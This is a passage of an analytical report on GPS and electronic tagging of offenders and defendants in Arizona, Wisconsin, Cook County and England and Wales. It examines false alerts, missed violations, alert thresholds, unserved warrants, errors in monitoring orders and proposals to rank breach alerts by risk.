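*Examining GPS Monitoring Alerts Triggered By Sex Offenders* (Armstrong and Freeman, 2011) covers everyone in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, who was sentenced to probation after 1 November 2006 and had to wear a GPS tag under this law. The study used the probation department's records and interviews with people involved in the programme. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance's summary of the study, *Gaylene Armstrong*, puts the sample at 154 people over two and a half years. Alerts caused by the equipment's limits took up a disproportionate amount of officers' time. Real violations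 of zones and schedules were relatively rare, and real violations were more likely to be tampering, which stopped the tag from tracking the person at all.

Armstrong and Freeman took the low rate of real violations as some evidence that GPS deters people. That evidence is weak because everyone they studied had to wear a tag, and many might have complied without one. Their worry that harmless alerts would make officers complacent about real ones is more convincing, given what happened in Los Angeles and Syracuse.

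Arizona's corrections department monitored a separate group of 140 people. It told lawmakers that it recorded 35,601 false positives and 463 confirmed violations in the 2007 fiscal year, according to the Arizona Capitol Times' *‘False positives’ hamper GPS monitoring* (2007), so only 1.3% of the reports were real. County probation offices reported a lower false-positive rate of about 70%. Omnilink, a GPS company, claimed that its system could reduce false positives by about 80%. That would have left the corrections department with about 7,100 false positives and the same 463 violations, so only 6% of reports would have been real, for the reason explained in the first section.

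The Arizona figures also depend on what staff counted as a false positive. They included dead batteries and unplugged phone lines, although a wearer can cause either on purpose, so some of the 35,601 may be real breaches. Wisconsin instead treated unexplained alerts as possible breaches and took people into custody. Its policy guards against the complacency that worried Armstrong and Freeman, but it also jails people whose tags fail for reasons they can't control.

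Barbara Broderick, Maricopa County's chief probation officer, expected the technical problems to be solved within three years. She advised against extending GPS too quickly to other groups before the technology improved.

### The department's reply

Cook told the Center, "There is no such thing as a 'false alert'." He was right about lost signals in a narrow sense, because McCormick's tag had lost contact, but an accurate alert can still lead to a false accusation against the wearer. The department's records for May 2017 also include 14 tamper alerts for which an inspection found no evidence of tampering. BI declined to answer the Center's questions.

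Cook also argued that the benefits of GPS outweighed its technical drawbacks, because people who know they are being tracked are less likely to offend and because their location history helps prosecute crimes and identify violations. Missing a real violation was a serious danger. In a partial review of department reports since January 2015, the Center found at least 89 people who had evaded GPS monitoring for some time, and officials could take days or weeks to find them. These cases are a good reason to investigate a lost signal quickly, but they don't explain why someone should spend three days in jail after police have found them at home.

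Cecelia Klingele, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, argued that the department should investigate without jailing people where possible, unless they posed an immediate risk to the public. George Drake, a corrections technology consultant, recommended replacing batteries after about 300 days rather than waiting for them to fail. This would address the most common reason for service requests in May 2017.

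By 2018, most of the people the Center interviewed said their tags malfunctioned less than before, and a defence lawyer in Madison said that better technology had largely solved her clients' problems. Massachusetts had replaced all 3,000 of its GPS tags in 2016 because of poor mobile coverage. The alerts its auditors later counted all came after that replacement, so alerts there still needed triage even with new equipment.

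### Changes since 2018

After the 2013 reports, Wisconsin lawmakers asked for a study of the technology's reliability, but it was one of 90 studies proposed that session and did not get enough support. The main documented changes since 2018 are to who has to wear a tag. By March 2021 the state was monitoring 2,393 people, 1,222 of them for life, according to the Wisconsin Legislative Fiscal Bureau.

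A federal appeals court upheld the lifetime monitoring law in 2016, the Wisconsin State Public Defender reported. The dispute then shifted to who counted as a repeat offender. In 2017 the state's attorney general decided that the term included people with several convictions from a single court proceeding. The state Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2023, and the department began removing tags that August. Prison Legal News' *Like Being Back in Jail* reports that a new law in April 2024 effectively reversed the ruling, which had applied to hundreds of people.

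The monitoring centre still operates around the clock. The August 2025 version of the Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *Electronic Monitoring Center* lists a phone number that wearers can call about equipment problems. If staff log the call, the wearer could have a dated record that the tag was failing before any alert, which Hicks did not have. Someone in a house like McCormick's grandmother's might need a landline to call.

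## Cook County, Illinois: false alerts and missed violations in one programme

Cook County, which includes Chicago, has had both false alerts and missed violations within a few years. In 2020 and 2021, sheriff's officers repeatedly went to the homes of people whose tags wrongly showed them outside. In November 2025, after a court department had taken over most of the monitoring, a tagged man allegedly set a train passenger on fire. His tag had raised several curfew alerts in the preceding days, but nobody had stopped him. Most people on tags in the county are awaiting trial and have not been convicted of the offence that led to the tag.

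### The sheriff's alerts

Cook County's sheriff began tagging people in 1989 to relieve a crowded jail. According to the *Electronic Monitoring Review* (2022), which the county commissioned from a consultancy and a court-reform group, 5,253 people awaiting trial were on tags there in March 2021. No other local government in the United States had as many. Los Angeles County, which has a much larger justice system, had 336, according to a 2020 survey.

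The sheriff supervised 3,686 of the 5,253 people, using GPS tags. The law treated them as in custody at home, so anyone who left without permission could face a felony charge of escape. The chief judge's probation department supervised the rest in a separate programme. Many of them had only a night curfew, and breaking it counted as a breach of bail.

A company called Track Group supplied the sheriff's equipment. Alerts went to an out-of-state call centre, where employees could make a note, phone the wearer through the tag, sound a siren on it or send officers to the home. Radical Innovation for Social Change, a University of Chicago research lab, supplied the sheriff with software and analysis. The lab told the county that more than 80% of Track Group's alerts were "false positives" and that each one needed manual review. It was concerned that these false positives would distract staff from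 more serious alerts.

*False Alarms*, a 2022 investigation by Chapman and Frazier, took this figure from the lab's slides, which a non-profit had obtained through a records request. The article doesn't give the period the slides cover or the lab's definition of "false", so it is unclear whether the lab counted alerts from flat batteries as false, as Arizona did.

The county's review gives a second figure, whose origin is clearer. Between April 2020 and April 2021, the monitoring system generated more than 167,000 alerts. The sheriff's staff recorded an outcome for about 19,000 of them and classed 52.8% of those as false alarms or equipment malfunctions. The reviewers could not establish what had happened to the 89% of alerts with no recorded outcome.

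Both figures may be right, since they seem to describe different stages. The lab counted alerts before anyone had screened them. The sheriff's staff probably saw mainly those that the call centre could not explain, and screening should remove more false alerts than real ones. If so, most of the alerts that reached officers were still false. The sheriff's statistics list only 17,061 alerts for almost the same year, about a tenth of the number the system generated, so anyone relying on them would have greatly underestimated how often the tags raised an alert.

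### Shannon Ross

Officers fitted Shannon Ross with a tag in February 2020, while he was awaiting trial for theft and illegal possession of a gun. He lived in Indiana and had to move to Chicago to join the programme, so he lost his job as a forklift operator. He told Chapman and Frazier that the tag raised a false alarm every day, indicating that he had left home. In his first week, he said, an officer pressed him to admit going out to the bin, which would have been a violation. Another officer advised him to film himself in his room whenever the alarm went off.

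By his account, officers came to his home more than 20 times in a year and a half, and sometimes handcuffed and questioned him in front of his children. Once they nearly arrested him, although he told them he had a video showing he had not left. He said they lost interest only when his girlfriend brought out the video. In September 2021 he was found not guilty of the gun charge.

Others described similar treatment. Charles Bobock said officers handcuffed him five times in eight days in May 2022. Jeremey Johnson, who posted more than 150 videos of his alerts online, said the call centre phoned him between midnight and 5 a.m. almost every night for a month to accuse him of being out. The public defender's office knew of at least three tags that had sounded an alarm while the wearer stood in front of a judge. The call centre's operator could not separate calls to Cook County's wearers from its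 other calls, so nobody knows how often this happened.

In reply to some of these complaints, the sheriff's office said that officers used handcuffs for safety and only for as long as reasonably necessary. It also said that it had told the contractor about the courtroom alarms and that the contractor had then changed its programming. The office said it could supply beacons for homes with poor reception and had issued them to 178 people. Bobock said officers told him he had not reached the threshold for one, and a spokesperson did not say what the threshold was. The spokesperson blamed "environmental interference" at his home and said the site was unsuitable for a beacon. The article includes no reply to the 80% figure.

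Judges should have been able to catch these errors, but Tracey Harkins, a defence lawyer, told Chapman and Frazier that most accepted the sheriff's progress reports without checking them. When the sheriff's office admitted a technical failure in one case, she said, the judge replied that GPS was "the most reliable thing in the world." She said she had seen 30 to 40 people sent back into custody based on these reports in about eight months. Prosecutors took action against one of her clients, Michael Matthews, and withdrew it after a local broadcaster covered the case. They said they had now seen a video proving that he was at home, but Harkins said they had had it for three months.

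Harkins represents people on tags, so the cases she sees are not a random sample. But the county's reviewers heard much the same from the lawyers and community organisations they interviewed. The most common complaint was that the system reported clients as out when they had never left. Deputies often took people into custody without telling their lawyers, who might find out only when the client appeared in court a day or two later. Better equipment would not have helped one lawyer's client, who did leave home, to fetch an escaped cat, and got into trouble for it.

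### Who was on a tag, and for how long

The county's review found that the typical person in the sheriff's programme was a man in his early thirties facing a felony charge. Nearly three-quarters of participants were Black, a much larger share than in the county's population. Gun possession was the most common type of charge. People released from the programme in the year to March 2021 had spent a median of 73 days on it. A few very long stays, the longest of them 1,378 days, raised the average to 129 days.

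Court staff used the Public Safety Assessment, which was meant to guide judges. It uses nine facts about a person's age, current charge and record to score the chance of a new crime, a new violent crime and a missed court date. A local framework then turned the three scores into one of seven recommendations, from release without conditions to jail. Nobody had tested whether the scores or the framework predicted behaviour in Cook County. After seeing a draft of the review, the chief judge's office commissioned Harvard Law School to test the scores.

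Many interviewees thought that judges did not rely much on the scores and used tags as a "safety net" for people who could have been released with less supervision. The reviewers took the surge in tagging in 2020 as further evidence, because the scoring had not changed. That is suggestive, but the pandemic gave judges a separate reason to empty the jail, and the reviewers never obtained data linking scores to decisions. Eileen O'Neill Burke, now the State's Attorney (the county's chief prosecutor), similarly said in FOX 32 Chicago's *Cook County chief judge announces review of electronic monitoring program* in 2025 that a judge who is unwilling either to detain or simply to release someone will "split the baby" and order a tag.

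The reviewers also compared people released with and without a tag between 2016 and 2018, and concluded that tags made no meaningful difference to whether people came to court or were arrested again. That conclusion is uncertain, because judges may have tagged the people who worried them most. If so, similar results could mean that the tags helped. Police re-arrested fewer than 1% of each group for a violent crime.

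The reviewers recommended merging the two programmes, tagging fewer people and checking every 60 days whether each person still needed a tag. They also wanted written, graduated responses to violations, with a judge's approval before anyone went back to jail. At the time, neither programme had clear written guidelines on which violations could lead to jail.

### From the sheriff to the court

The merger began on 1 April 2025, when the sheriff stopped accepting new people and the chief judge's office took over all new orders. The Circuit Court of Cook County's November 2025 statement, *Office of the Chief Judge Addresses Electronic Monitoring Procedures Following Recent Incident*, describes a move from home detention run by law enforcement to a model based on compliance. Probation staff could not make arrests and could involve the police only if there was a clear threat to public safety, such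 as someone cutting off a tag or entering a prohibited area.

The monitoring centre looked at every alert first, about 8,500 a week, or roughly four for each of the 2,000 to 2,500 people on tags. Staff reported major violations to the prosecutor and the court within 72 hours and left lesser ones until the next court date. An absence from home counted as a major violation only after 48 hours.

The office had previously also sent "escalated" alerts to prosecutors, but it stopped after the State's Attorney's Office raised concerns about the number. Particle News' *New Cook County chief judge orders urgent review of electronic monitoring program* (2025), an automated news summary, reports that Burke disputed having asked for the alerts to stop. Both accounts could be true, because prosecutors could have complained about the number of alerts without asking for them to end. Prosecutors were no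 longer receiving these alerts when Lawrence Reed's tag began to trigger them.

### Lawrence Reed

Federal prosecutors allege that at about 9 p.m. on 17 November 2025, Reed poured a liquid over a passenger on a Blue Line train in central Chicago and set her on fire. Bethany MaGee, who was 26, survived with severe burns. The indictment, published by the Justice Department (2025), alleges that he used petrol and a lighter, and also accuses him of setting fire to City Hall three days earlier. CBS News' *Lawrence Reed, man charged with setting woman on fire* reported in August 2026 that a judge was still considering whether he was mentally fit to stand trial.

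Reed was already on an electronic tag with a curfew because of an alleged attack in August on a social worker at a psychiatric hospital, according to CBS News' *Lawrence Reed, charged with setting woman on fire on CTA train*. At a hearing in that case, the judge had told prosecutors she could not keep everybody in jail just because the State's Attorney wanted her to, WRGA News reported from the transcript.

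Fox News reported that, according to a court filing in the same case, his tag recorded unauthorised absences, late returns and escalated alerts on 9, 12–13 and 14–15 November, and again on the 15th. Another curfew alert went out just after noon on the day of the attack, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Family IDs woman set on fire on CTA*. The local crime site CWB Chicago, quoted in Capitol Fax's *Roundup* (2026), reported that the court's own monitoring centre received several of the alerts and took no effective action.

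The rules partly explain this. The filing describes no absence of two full days, so each absence, taken alone, could wait until the next court date. As with David Renz in Syracuse in 2013, nobody seems to have treated the series of alerts as more serious than any single alert.

Counting each person's alerts and acting when there are too many could have gone badly wrong in Cook County, because a simple count would have picked out Ross before Reed. Ross, by his own account, had a false alarm every day for a year and a half, while Reed had violations on about five occasions in nine days. A high count is a good reason to find out why a tag keeps raising alerts. Doing so might have led to a beacon for Ross and to Reed's case going before a judge.

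### The three-hour rule

Charles Beach became chief judge in December 2025 and ordered an urgent review of how staff reported and acted on violations. The Circuit Court of Cook County announced the changes on 28 January 2026 in *Circuit Court Strengthens Electronic Monitoring Oversight and Response Protocols*. An absence became a major violation after three hours instead of 48, and major violations had to go back to court within 24 hours. Weekend hearings would start in February. The sheriff agreed to serve warrants for major violations faster, although judges could still decline to issue them.

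CBS News' *Cook County Chief Judge announces changes to electronic monitoring program* reports that the chief judge's office could not immediately say whether Reed would have met the new threshold on the day of the attack. If he left home just before the noon alert and stayed out, he would have passed the three-hour mark in mid-afternoon, about six hours before the attack, but the rule would have allowed the court until the next day to hear the case. His earlier absences would have given the court a better chance to intervene, if any of them lasted three hours.

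The new rule soon raised the number of people the court counted as absent without leave (AWOL). In May 2026, ABC7 Chicago's *8% of people on electronic monitoring in Cook County are AWOL* reported that the share had been 4% before the change. The Circuit Court of Cook County (2026) attributed the increase to better detection, because the total number of alarms had not risen.

That probably explains the increase, but it does not establish that the additional cases were real. The court counts a flat battery or a lost connection as AWOL, as well as an absence from home. Someone like Cody McCormick, whose tag lost contact in his grandmother's basement in Wisconsin, could count as AWOL without leaving the house. Probation staff are supposed to rule out device problems before they file a report, but the court did not publish how often they did.

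### Where to set the threshold

Waiting longer before acting on an alert filters out some false ones. A tag that briefly places someone across the street usually corrects itself, and a phone that loses its connection usually reconnects. But many real absences are also short, so waiting also causes real violations to be missed.

Suppose a programme receives 1,000 alerts a week for people apparently missing from home, and 800 are false, in line with the University of Chicago figure. The other numbers in this table are invented.

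| Staff act after | Real absences acted on, of 200 | False alerts acted on, of 800 | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| 3 hours | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 15 minutes | 180 | 400 | 31% |

Moving from 48 hours to three catches 56 more real absences and affects 38 more people who were at home. Moving again to 15 minutes catches another 120 real absences but affects another 360 people who were at home, so only one in four of the added cases is real. Whether a change is worthwhile depends on the mix of cases it adds, not on the share in the last column.

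Whether one in four is good enough depends on the harm done by each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real, *M* the average harm from ignoring a real one and *F* the harm from acting on a false one. Acting does less harm than ignoring the alert when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

At one in four, acting is therefore worthwhile only if ignoring a real absence is more than three times as harmful as acting on a false alert. (This assumes that acting on a real alert prevents the harm. If it often doesn't, *p* has to be higher.)

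People understandably disagree about *M* and *F* because they think of different cases. *M* is an average over all real absences, including that of the man who chased his cat, and most people who come home late hurt nobody, so it is lower than the MaGee case alone would suggest. Someone thinking of Ross will put *F* high, because he was handcuffed in front of his children, and a person who goes back to jail can lose a job or a home.

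*F* also depends on how staff respond to an alert. A daytime phone call barely inconveniences the wearer, so it makes sense even when the alert is probably false. Handcuffing or jailing someone requires much better evidence. The sheriff's programme often handcuffed people immediately on weak evidence, while the court's programme before January 2026 did very little for the first 48 hours. A programme can avoid some of this trade-off by responding in steps, as the 2022 review recommended, and by getting better evidence before each step. The three-hour rule fits this approach fairly well because it leads to a judge and not directly to an arrest. However, it protects people in Ross's position only if the judge is willing to hear that the tag may be wrong.

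### Warrants that nobody served

A lower threshold also helps little if the later steps fail, as two cases since January suggest they do. Alphanso Talley was wearing an electronic tag while awaiting trial for an alleged carjacking. Prosecutors say he stayed out all night on 8 March 2026 and let the tag's battery run down, which raised an alert that his whereabouts were unknown. According to Fox News' *Reporter's Notebook* (2026), an opinion piece that relies on the prosecutors' account, more than 48 hours passed before the judge heard about it. The limit under the new rules is 24 hours.

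The judge then issued a warrant because Talley had missed a court date, not because he had broken the terms of his electronic monitoring. Sources told CBS News that a warrant for a monitoring violation would have led the sheriff to speed up the search (*Man accused of killing Chicago police officer had escaped electronic monitoring*). Police arrested Talley on 25 April after a shop robbery. He is accused of shooting two officers in hospital while in custody, killing one, John Bartholomew.

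In October 2026, prosecutors charged Chevazz Campbell with murdering Julian Mobley, a cleaner at a Chicago train station. Campbell was on a tag and had broken his curfew repeatedly. Prosecutors had filed probation violations against him at least four times, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *CTA unions speak after fatal stabbing of worker*. The chief judge's office said it had issued warrants that law enforcement failed to carry out. CBS News' *Cook County State's Attorney Eileen Burke says murder of CTA janitor proof* reported that the sheriff prioritised warrants for violent crimes and that Campbell's tag related to retail theft.

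In Campbell's case, staff noticed the violations and a judge acted on them, but the warrants then joined another queue. The three-hour rule probably makes that queue longer, because more absences now reach a judge. The sheriff's office has to sort the warrants somehow, and sorting by the original charge is quick. But it leaves out how often someone has broken curfew since, which was the most recent information anyone had about Campbell.

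Burke has concluded that the law should be stricter. She wants to keep people accused of violence off tags, make sure officers serve warrants, and stop people earning credit towards a sentence for time spent at home. She has also called for the repeal of protections in the state's Pretrial Fairness Act, which gives people on tags time to move freely for things such as shopping and looking for work. Without that free time, going out for food without permission would again be a violation, and the tags would raise more alerts that are accurate but harmless. The Chicago Tribune's editorial board supported her in September 2026. In *Chicago Tribune Calls to Repeal Human Rights Protections* (2026), the Coalition to End Money Bond accused both of relying on fear and misinformation. In October Burke said that her proposals were "running into a brick wall in the legislature."

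## England and Wales: from tag alert to enforcement

In England and Wales, two private companies handle an alert before it reaches an official who can act on it, whereas Cook County's court runs its own monitoring centre. Allied Universal Electronic Monitoring supplies the tags and the software that raises alerts. Serco fits the tags and runs the monitoring centre.

The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, examined the process from tag alert to enforcement in July 2026. Its staff interviewed officials and suppliers, read more than 800 documents, and observed work at a probation centre in Birkenhead, Serco's premises in Warrington and a police station in Sidcup. They used the prison and probation service's own data and did not check its accuracy.

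### The two contracts

The Ministry of Justice awarded the contracts in autumn 2023. Serco's is worth £330 million and Allied's £175 million, counting possible extensions, and both run until April 2030. Serco took over from Capita in May 2024, and by October it had 7,000 overdue visits to fit, check or remove tags. It cleared most of that backlog within a month, but in most months between August 2024 and July 2025 it sent fewer than half of its breach notifications within the time that the full contract would have allowed.

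The ministry could not penalise Serco for this because it had cut the binding targets from 14 to four while the company moved to new systems, and none of the four covered breach notifications. The full set took effect in November 2025, a year later than planned. By March 2026 Serco met all 14 targets, and in April it sent 97% of its breach information to outside officials on time.

Most of these targets measure speed. Serco meets the one for fitting tags if it makes two attempts by the deadline in 95% of cases, whether or not anybody answers the door. It met that target in February 2026, when it tagged only 62% of the people it visited. Similarly, a report sent on time can meet the targets for breaches even if the person never left home. Allied's two targets are for keeping its system available and resolving technical incidents, and it could meet both even if the tags raised thousands of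 false alerts. Neither company has a target for how many alerts are false or how many real breaches staff close by mistake. The prison and probation service plans to develop quality standards for breach packs.

### Up to 53 hours

Even when Serco meets its deadlines, an official may wait two days for the details of a breach. The contract groups breaches into 24-hour periods, from 07:00 to 06:59 the next morning. After each period ends, Serco has three hours to notify the official of any breach and 29 hours to send the breach pack.

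| Time of breach | First notification due | Breach pack due | Longest wait for the pack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 07:00 | Tuesday, 10:00 | Wednesday, 12:00 | 53 hours |
| Monday, 19:00 | Tuesday, 10:00 | Wednesday, 12:00 | 41 hours |
| Tuesday, 06:59 | Tuesday, 10:00 | Wednesday, 12:00 | 29 hours |

The middle row applies to someone who misses the start of an evening curfew. The grouping also means that Serco may take a day longer to report a breach at 07:00 than one at 06:59.

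These are maximum times. In February 2026 Serco was sending packs within 20 hours of an alert on average, though some may have taken much longer. The contract requires a faster response for "specials", a group of fewer than 100 people who pose a high or very high risk of serious harm, including some terrorism cases. The deadlines for everyone else surprised some of the auditors' interviewees, who had assumed police or probation staff would act immediately. Probation staff in one office said the contracted times felt too long.

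Waiting to review an alert can help, since a tag that has lost contact may later upload its stored positions, and the police need good evidence to arrest someone. But a 41-hour delay also makes the review worse, because it is too late to knock on the door and check whether the wearer is in, and a wearer who was at home all evening has to prove it two days afterwards.

The Independent's *Warnings over curfew risk for domestic abuse victims* describes an earlier inspection, based on cases from summer 2021, which found that probation officers had no direct access to live GPS data. They had to request it and could wait up to three days, even for high-risk offenders. The ministry had abandoned a plan to give them real-time access. The prison and probation service has since developed EM Data Insights to give officers rapid access, and planned to pilot it from June 2026 and introduce it nationally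 that autumn.

### What officials do with a breach pack

Police forces follow a process called Receive, Assess, Decide and Update, in which an officer receives information about a breach, assesses it, decides how to respond and tells Serco the decision. No force has a target time for responding, and forces have no agreed way of deciding which cases come first. The ministry cannot impose either, because the police are operationally independent. Probation has few deadlines of its own. One requires administrative staff to prompt the probation officer if nobody has recorded an outcome after five days.

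When the auditors visited a police force, they saw long gaps in the monitoring of high-risk offenders alongside short gaps and technical faults. Staff often appeared to treat them all alike. Officers have discretion to respond differently, but the auditors saw no sign that the process helped them do so. The auditors made only a few visits, so this is weak evidence about the whole country.

The ministry's figures show little about what this work achieves, so the auditors list the number of breaches that end in enforcement as unknown. Serco's staff must review every alert, but at most half of alerts lead to a breach pack. Officials record an outcome for about a quarter of the packs, and nearly half of those outcomes are "no further action". If officials record an outcome for 27 of 100 packs, about 13 end in no further action and 14 in a response, such as a warning or a return to court. The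 share of packs that officials acted on could then be between 14%, if none of the other 73 led to a response, and 87%, if all of them did.

They also took the figures as a sign of unnecessary alerts and workload, although some of the breaches that led to no further action may have been real ones that nobody had time to pursue. Probation staff told the auditors that they often responded late or not at all. In March 2026 the service was short of about 2,200 full-time staff, and between 2023 and 2025 it missed 31% of its target appointments with offenders because of unmanageable workloads. The police complained that when they took someone back to court for breaching bail, the court frequently imposed the same conditions again. The auditors could not verify how often this happens, because neither the ministry nor the courts service routinely analyses the outcomes. If the police are right, officers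 have little reason to spend hours on an arrest, even when the pack contains good evidence.

### The joint inspection

Two inspectorates examined these decisions more directly in Criminal Justice Joint Inspectorates' *Electronic monitoring in practice*, published on 29 October 2026. HMICFRS, which inspects police forces, led the part on breaches of bail, and HM Inspectorate of Probation led the part on people serving community sentences or released from prison on licence, according to HMICFRS's *The police response to electronically monitored bail conditions* (2026). People on licence can be returned to prison if they break its conditions.

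According to LBC's *Victims ‘put at risk’ by major delays in fitting electronic tags* (2026), which covered an early briefing, the inspectors looked at 180 people whose court order or licence included monitoring. In cases with a major violation, it had been raised and explored only 46% of the time. The sample excluded people on bail, so the finding concerns probation, not the police.

The 46% is based only on those of the 180 who had a major violation, so it is less precise than a figure based on all 180 would be. If there were 60 such cases, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 33% to 59%. Even at 59%, officers would have left about four in ten major violations unexplored.

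This is more informative than the ministry's figures because it leaves out trivial breaches. An officer might reasonably ignore a tag that was out of contact for ten minutes, but triviality can't explain silence about a major violation. The finding does not establish why officers were silent. They may have had too little time, given up on packs they found long and hard to interpret, or received the pack after the next appointment.

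Asking the wearer about a violation can also protect them, because they often have the only account of what happened besides the tag data. If nobody asks, another official may later rely on the violation when deciding whether to send them back to prison. HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Effective Practice* (2026), a set of training materials published with the inspection, includes a video based on a survey of people on tags, so that officers can learn from their experiences.

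The materials also include a one-page desk aid for probation officers. In it, the inspectorate asks whether the monitoring information confirms or challenges "what I am being told" and whether the officer is "acting on the information". These are good questions for an officer who tends to ignore alerts, but less helpful for one who tends to believe them. The only question relevant to false alerts is whether someone has resolved any equipment problems, and it appears under the delivery of monitoring, before the questions about what the data mean.

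Martin Jones, the chief inspector of probation, warned that tagging could create a "false sense of assurance" if professional practice did not match the technology. A ministry spokesman replied that public protection was its priority. He told LBC that the government was putting £100 million into expanding tagging, that tag installation rates had risen by nearly 50% since 2024, and that the probation service would recruit 1,300 trainee officers this year, after 2,300 in the previous two. More officers might well help, since workload is one plausible reason for the 46%, but each additional tag adds alerts for the same officers to deal with.

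The ministry has a better argument in an evaluation it published in 2025, which found that reoffending within 12 months was about 11 percentage points lower among people on community orders who wore a radio frequency tag, and about eight points lower among those with suspended sentences. The National Audit Office noted that the evaluation could not fully separate the effect of the tag from that of the curfew that came with it, and that the tagged and untagged groups may have differed in other ways. A second evaluation, which used court reconvictions, found smaller differences. If tags do reduce offending even when officials respond poorly, it is probably because wearers expect someone to be watching. They may stop expecting this if they break curfew several times and hear nothing.

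### When the order is wrong

An alert depends on the electronic monitoring order as well as the tag. Courts, prisons, probation staff and the Home Office use the order to tell Serco where the wearer should be and when. Serco receives about 220 new orders a day, and the prison and probation service estimates that one in four contains an error, which would be about 55 a day. Court staff told the auditors that they often typed orders by hand during live hearings, under time pressure. A new ordering system was supposed to solve this, but about 21% of its orders still contained errors in May 2026, and the service did not expect to introduce it everywhere until December.

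The auditors say these errors cause delay and extra work. They do not link the errors to wrong alerts, but the way the software works suggests that some would cause them. If a court sets a curfew from 9 p.m. and a clerk enters 7 p.m., a wearer who comes home at 8:30 p.m. will trigger a false alert even though every sensor reading is correct. If the court sets 7 p.m. and the clerk enters 9 p.m., the wearer can come home two hours late every night without triggering an alert.

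Human review is poorly suited to catching this kind of error. An employee at the monitoring centre who checks the alert against the schedule will find that they agree, because both contain the same mistake. The breach pack will show a clear record of absence during curfew hours. To find the error, someone has to check the court's original order or take the wearer seriously when he says that his curfew starts at nine. An exclusion zone missing from the record is even harder to notice, because the wearer has no reason to complain.

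It is not known how many of the 21% are errors of this kind. Many involve missing paperwork or too little personal information, which Serco's staff can notice and request. That delays the tag but does not produce a false alert. A plausible but wrong time or address is more dangerous because nobody has a reason to question it. According to a review for the ministry, Serco often has to correct other agencies' errors because no one is properly accountable for creating orders.

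Orders can also go out of date, for example when someone gets permission to work a late shift, or when a curfew ends but the record stays open. The prison and probation service found that it had left some records active by mistake. Serco was also slow to collect tags during its first year. From October 2024 to July 2025, it completed between 43% and 68% of ordinary removal visits on time each month, so some people wore tags for longer than they should have. Those tags could have kept raising alerts if no one had closed the order.

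In other cases the order itself creates the danger, even when the software works correctly. Inspectors who examined 172 cases in 2021 found that courts and prisons had placed domestic abusers on curfew in homes they shared with potential victims. Staff had carried out domestic abuse checks before a court imposed a tag in only 37% of the community sentence cases. In such a home, the system records the man as compliant while he stays with the person he might hurt, and raises an alert if he leaves during curfew hours.

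### People with an order and no working tag

Officials cannot respond to alerts from people who have no tag. In March 2026 the prison and probation service was reviewing about 8,900 cases in which its records showed an active order but no tag, or 24% of everyone who was supposed to have one. This was the most widely reported number in the audit, but it could be higher or lower than the number of people who were actually unmonitored, because it included orders that had ended but remained open on the system and left out people whose tags had stopped communicating.

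The Ministry of Justice's *Electronic monitoring statistics publication England and Wales March 2026* (2026) explains that the ministry paused its tagging statistics during a change of supplier, then revised its definition of who counts as monitored. It now counts a person as unmonitored if they have an order but no tag, or if their device has been disconnected for 14 days or more. Solicitor News' *Electronic tagging numbers drop after data clean-up reveals expired monitoring orders* (2026) reports that the number of people with assigned equipment fell from 28,687 in March to 27,847 in June after the ministry removed expired records.

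A lower estimate appeared in October. UA.News' *Over 5,000 offenders in England and Wales did not receive electronic tags* relays a Guardian article about research by the Institute for Government, a think tank. It puts the number of people who should have had a tag but did not at more than 5,000 between January and April, or 15% of those with an order. Nearly 1,600 others had devices that sent no signal for two weeks, because of technical faults or flat batteries. (The article blames probation staff for not fitting the tags, but fitting them is Serco's job.)

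The gap between 8,900 and 5,000 may be due mostly to outdated records. If 8,900 people are 24% of the total, the total is about 37,000. If 5,000 are 15%, it is about 33,000. Removing several thousand inactive orders before calculating the lower figure would explain the difference of roughly 4,000 between these totals. This is only an inference, and the two counts may also cover different dates.

Adding the silent devices to the lower figure gives about 6,600 people, or a fifth of those with an order. Even this more favourable estimate exceeds the 15% that the prison and probation service has set as the most it will tolerate. The service has acknowledged that it was probably above that limit.

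Unlike a tag that nobody fitted, each of the 1,600 silent devices should have raised an alert when it lost contact. If those alerts were raised, the monitoring centre had the information on the first day, but two weeks later nobody had restored the signal.

The service told the auditors that it checks serious further offences for links to monitoring failures and had not found an increase. But the auditors concluded that the service could not reliably identify how long people went unmonitored or whether they reoffended in that time. The joint inspection found that Serco had fitted only 55% of GPS and radio frequency tags on time, and that some people had waited up to five months. According to LBC, these delays led to repeated breaches of curfews and other conditions.

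### Ranking alerts by risk

The auditors recommended that the prison and probation service and its partners consider handling alerts and breaches according to risk. The volume of alerts supports this recommendation. The ministry estimates that there are 530,000 to 3 million alerts a year, or roughly 1,450 to 8,200 a day. If each took ten minutes to review, the work would occupy between 30 and 171 people on eight-hour shifts every day, not counting the time police and probation staff spend on breach packs. The Sentencing Act 2026 will add many more tags. In a statement accompanying the audit, Gareth Davies, the head of the National Audit Office, said the ministry should address the problems before it expands the service (National Audit Office, 2026).

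Ranking should help staff find more of the serious breaches. In an invented example, police and probation staff receive 1,000 breach packs in a week, 50 of them about serious breaches, and have time to examine 300 properly. A fairly good ranking puts 40 of those 50 in the top 300.

| Packs that staff examine | Serious breaches seen | Serious breaches missed |
|---|---|---|
| The first 300 to arrive | 15 | 35 |
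| The 300 with the highest rank | 40 | 10 |

This is a large improvement, and fairness is not a good reason to defend the first row. But the ranking also changes which breaches staff miss. Every serious breach has the same 30% chance of attention when staff work in order of arrival, whereas working by rank makes them miss the same kinds of breach every week. Because nobody opens those packs, the errors in the ranking go unnoticed.

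American agencies have made mistakes of this sort with much simpler rules. Syracuse ranked tamper alerts by duration when it stopped receiving those of less than five minutes, so it never saw David Renz's 40 short ones. The sheriff in Cook County ranked warrants by the original charge, which put Chevazz Campbell's theft case behind the violent ones despite his repeated curfew violations. If domestic abuse checks in England and Wales are still as patchy as they were in 2021, a ranking based on recorded risk would place some abusers low because nobody had looked up their history.

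One remedy is to keep examining a few low-ranked packs, chosen at random. Suppose staff examine the top 270 packs, which contain 39 of the serious breaches, and use the time they save to open 30 of the other 730, which contain the remaining 11. They would still see about 39 serious breaches in total, almost as many as before. About one every two weeks, or 23 a year, would be a breach that the ranking had placed too low. Since staff open about one in 24 of the low-ranked packs, each serious breach they find there represents roughly 24 among all the low-ranked packs. If most of the 23 involved the same type of alert or the same group of people, staff would know what to change.

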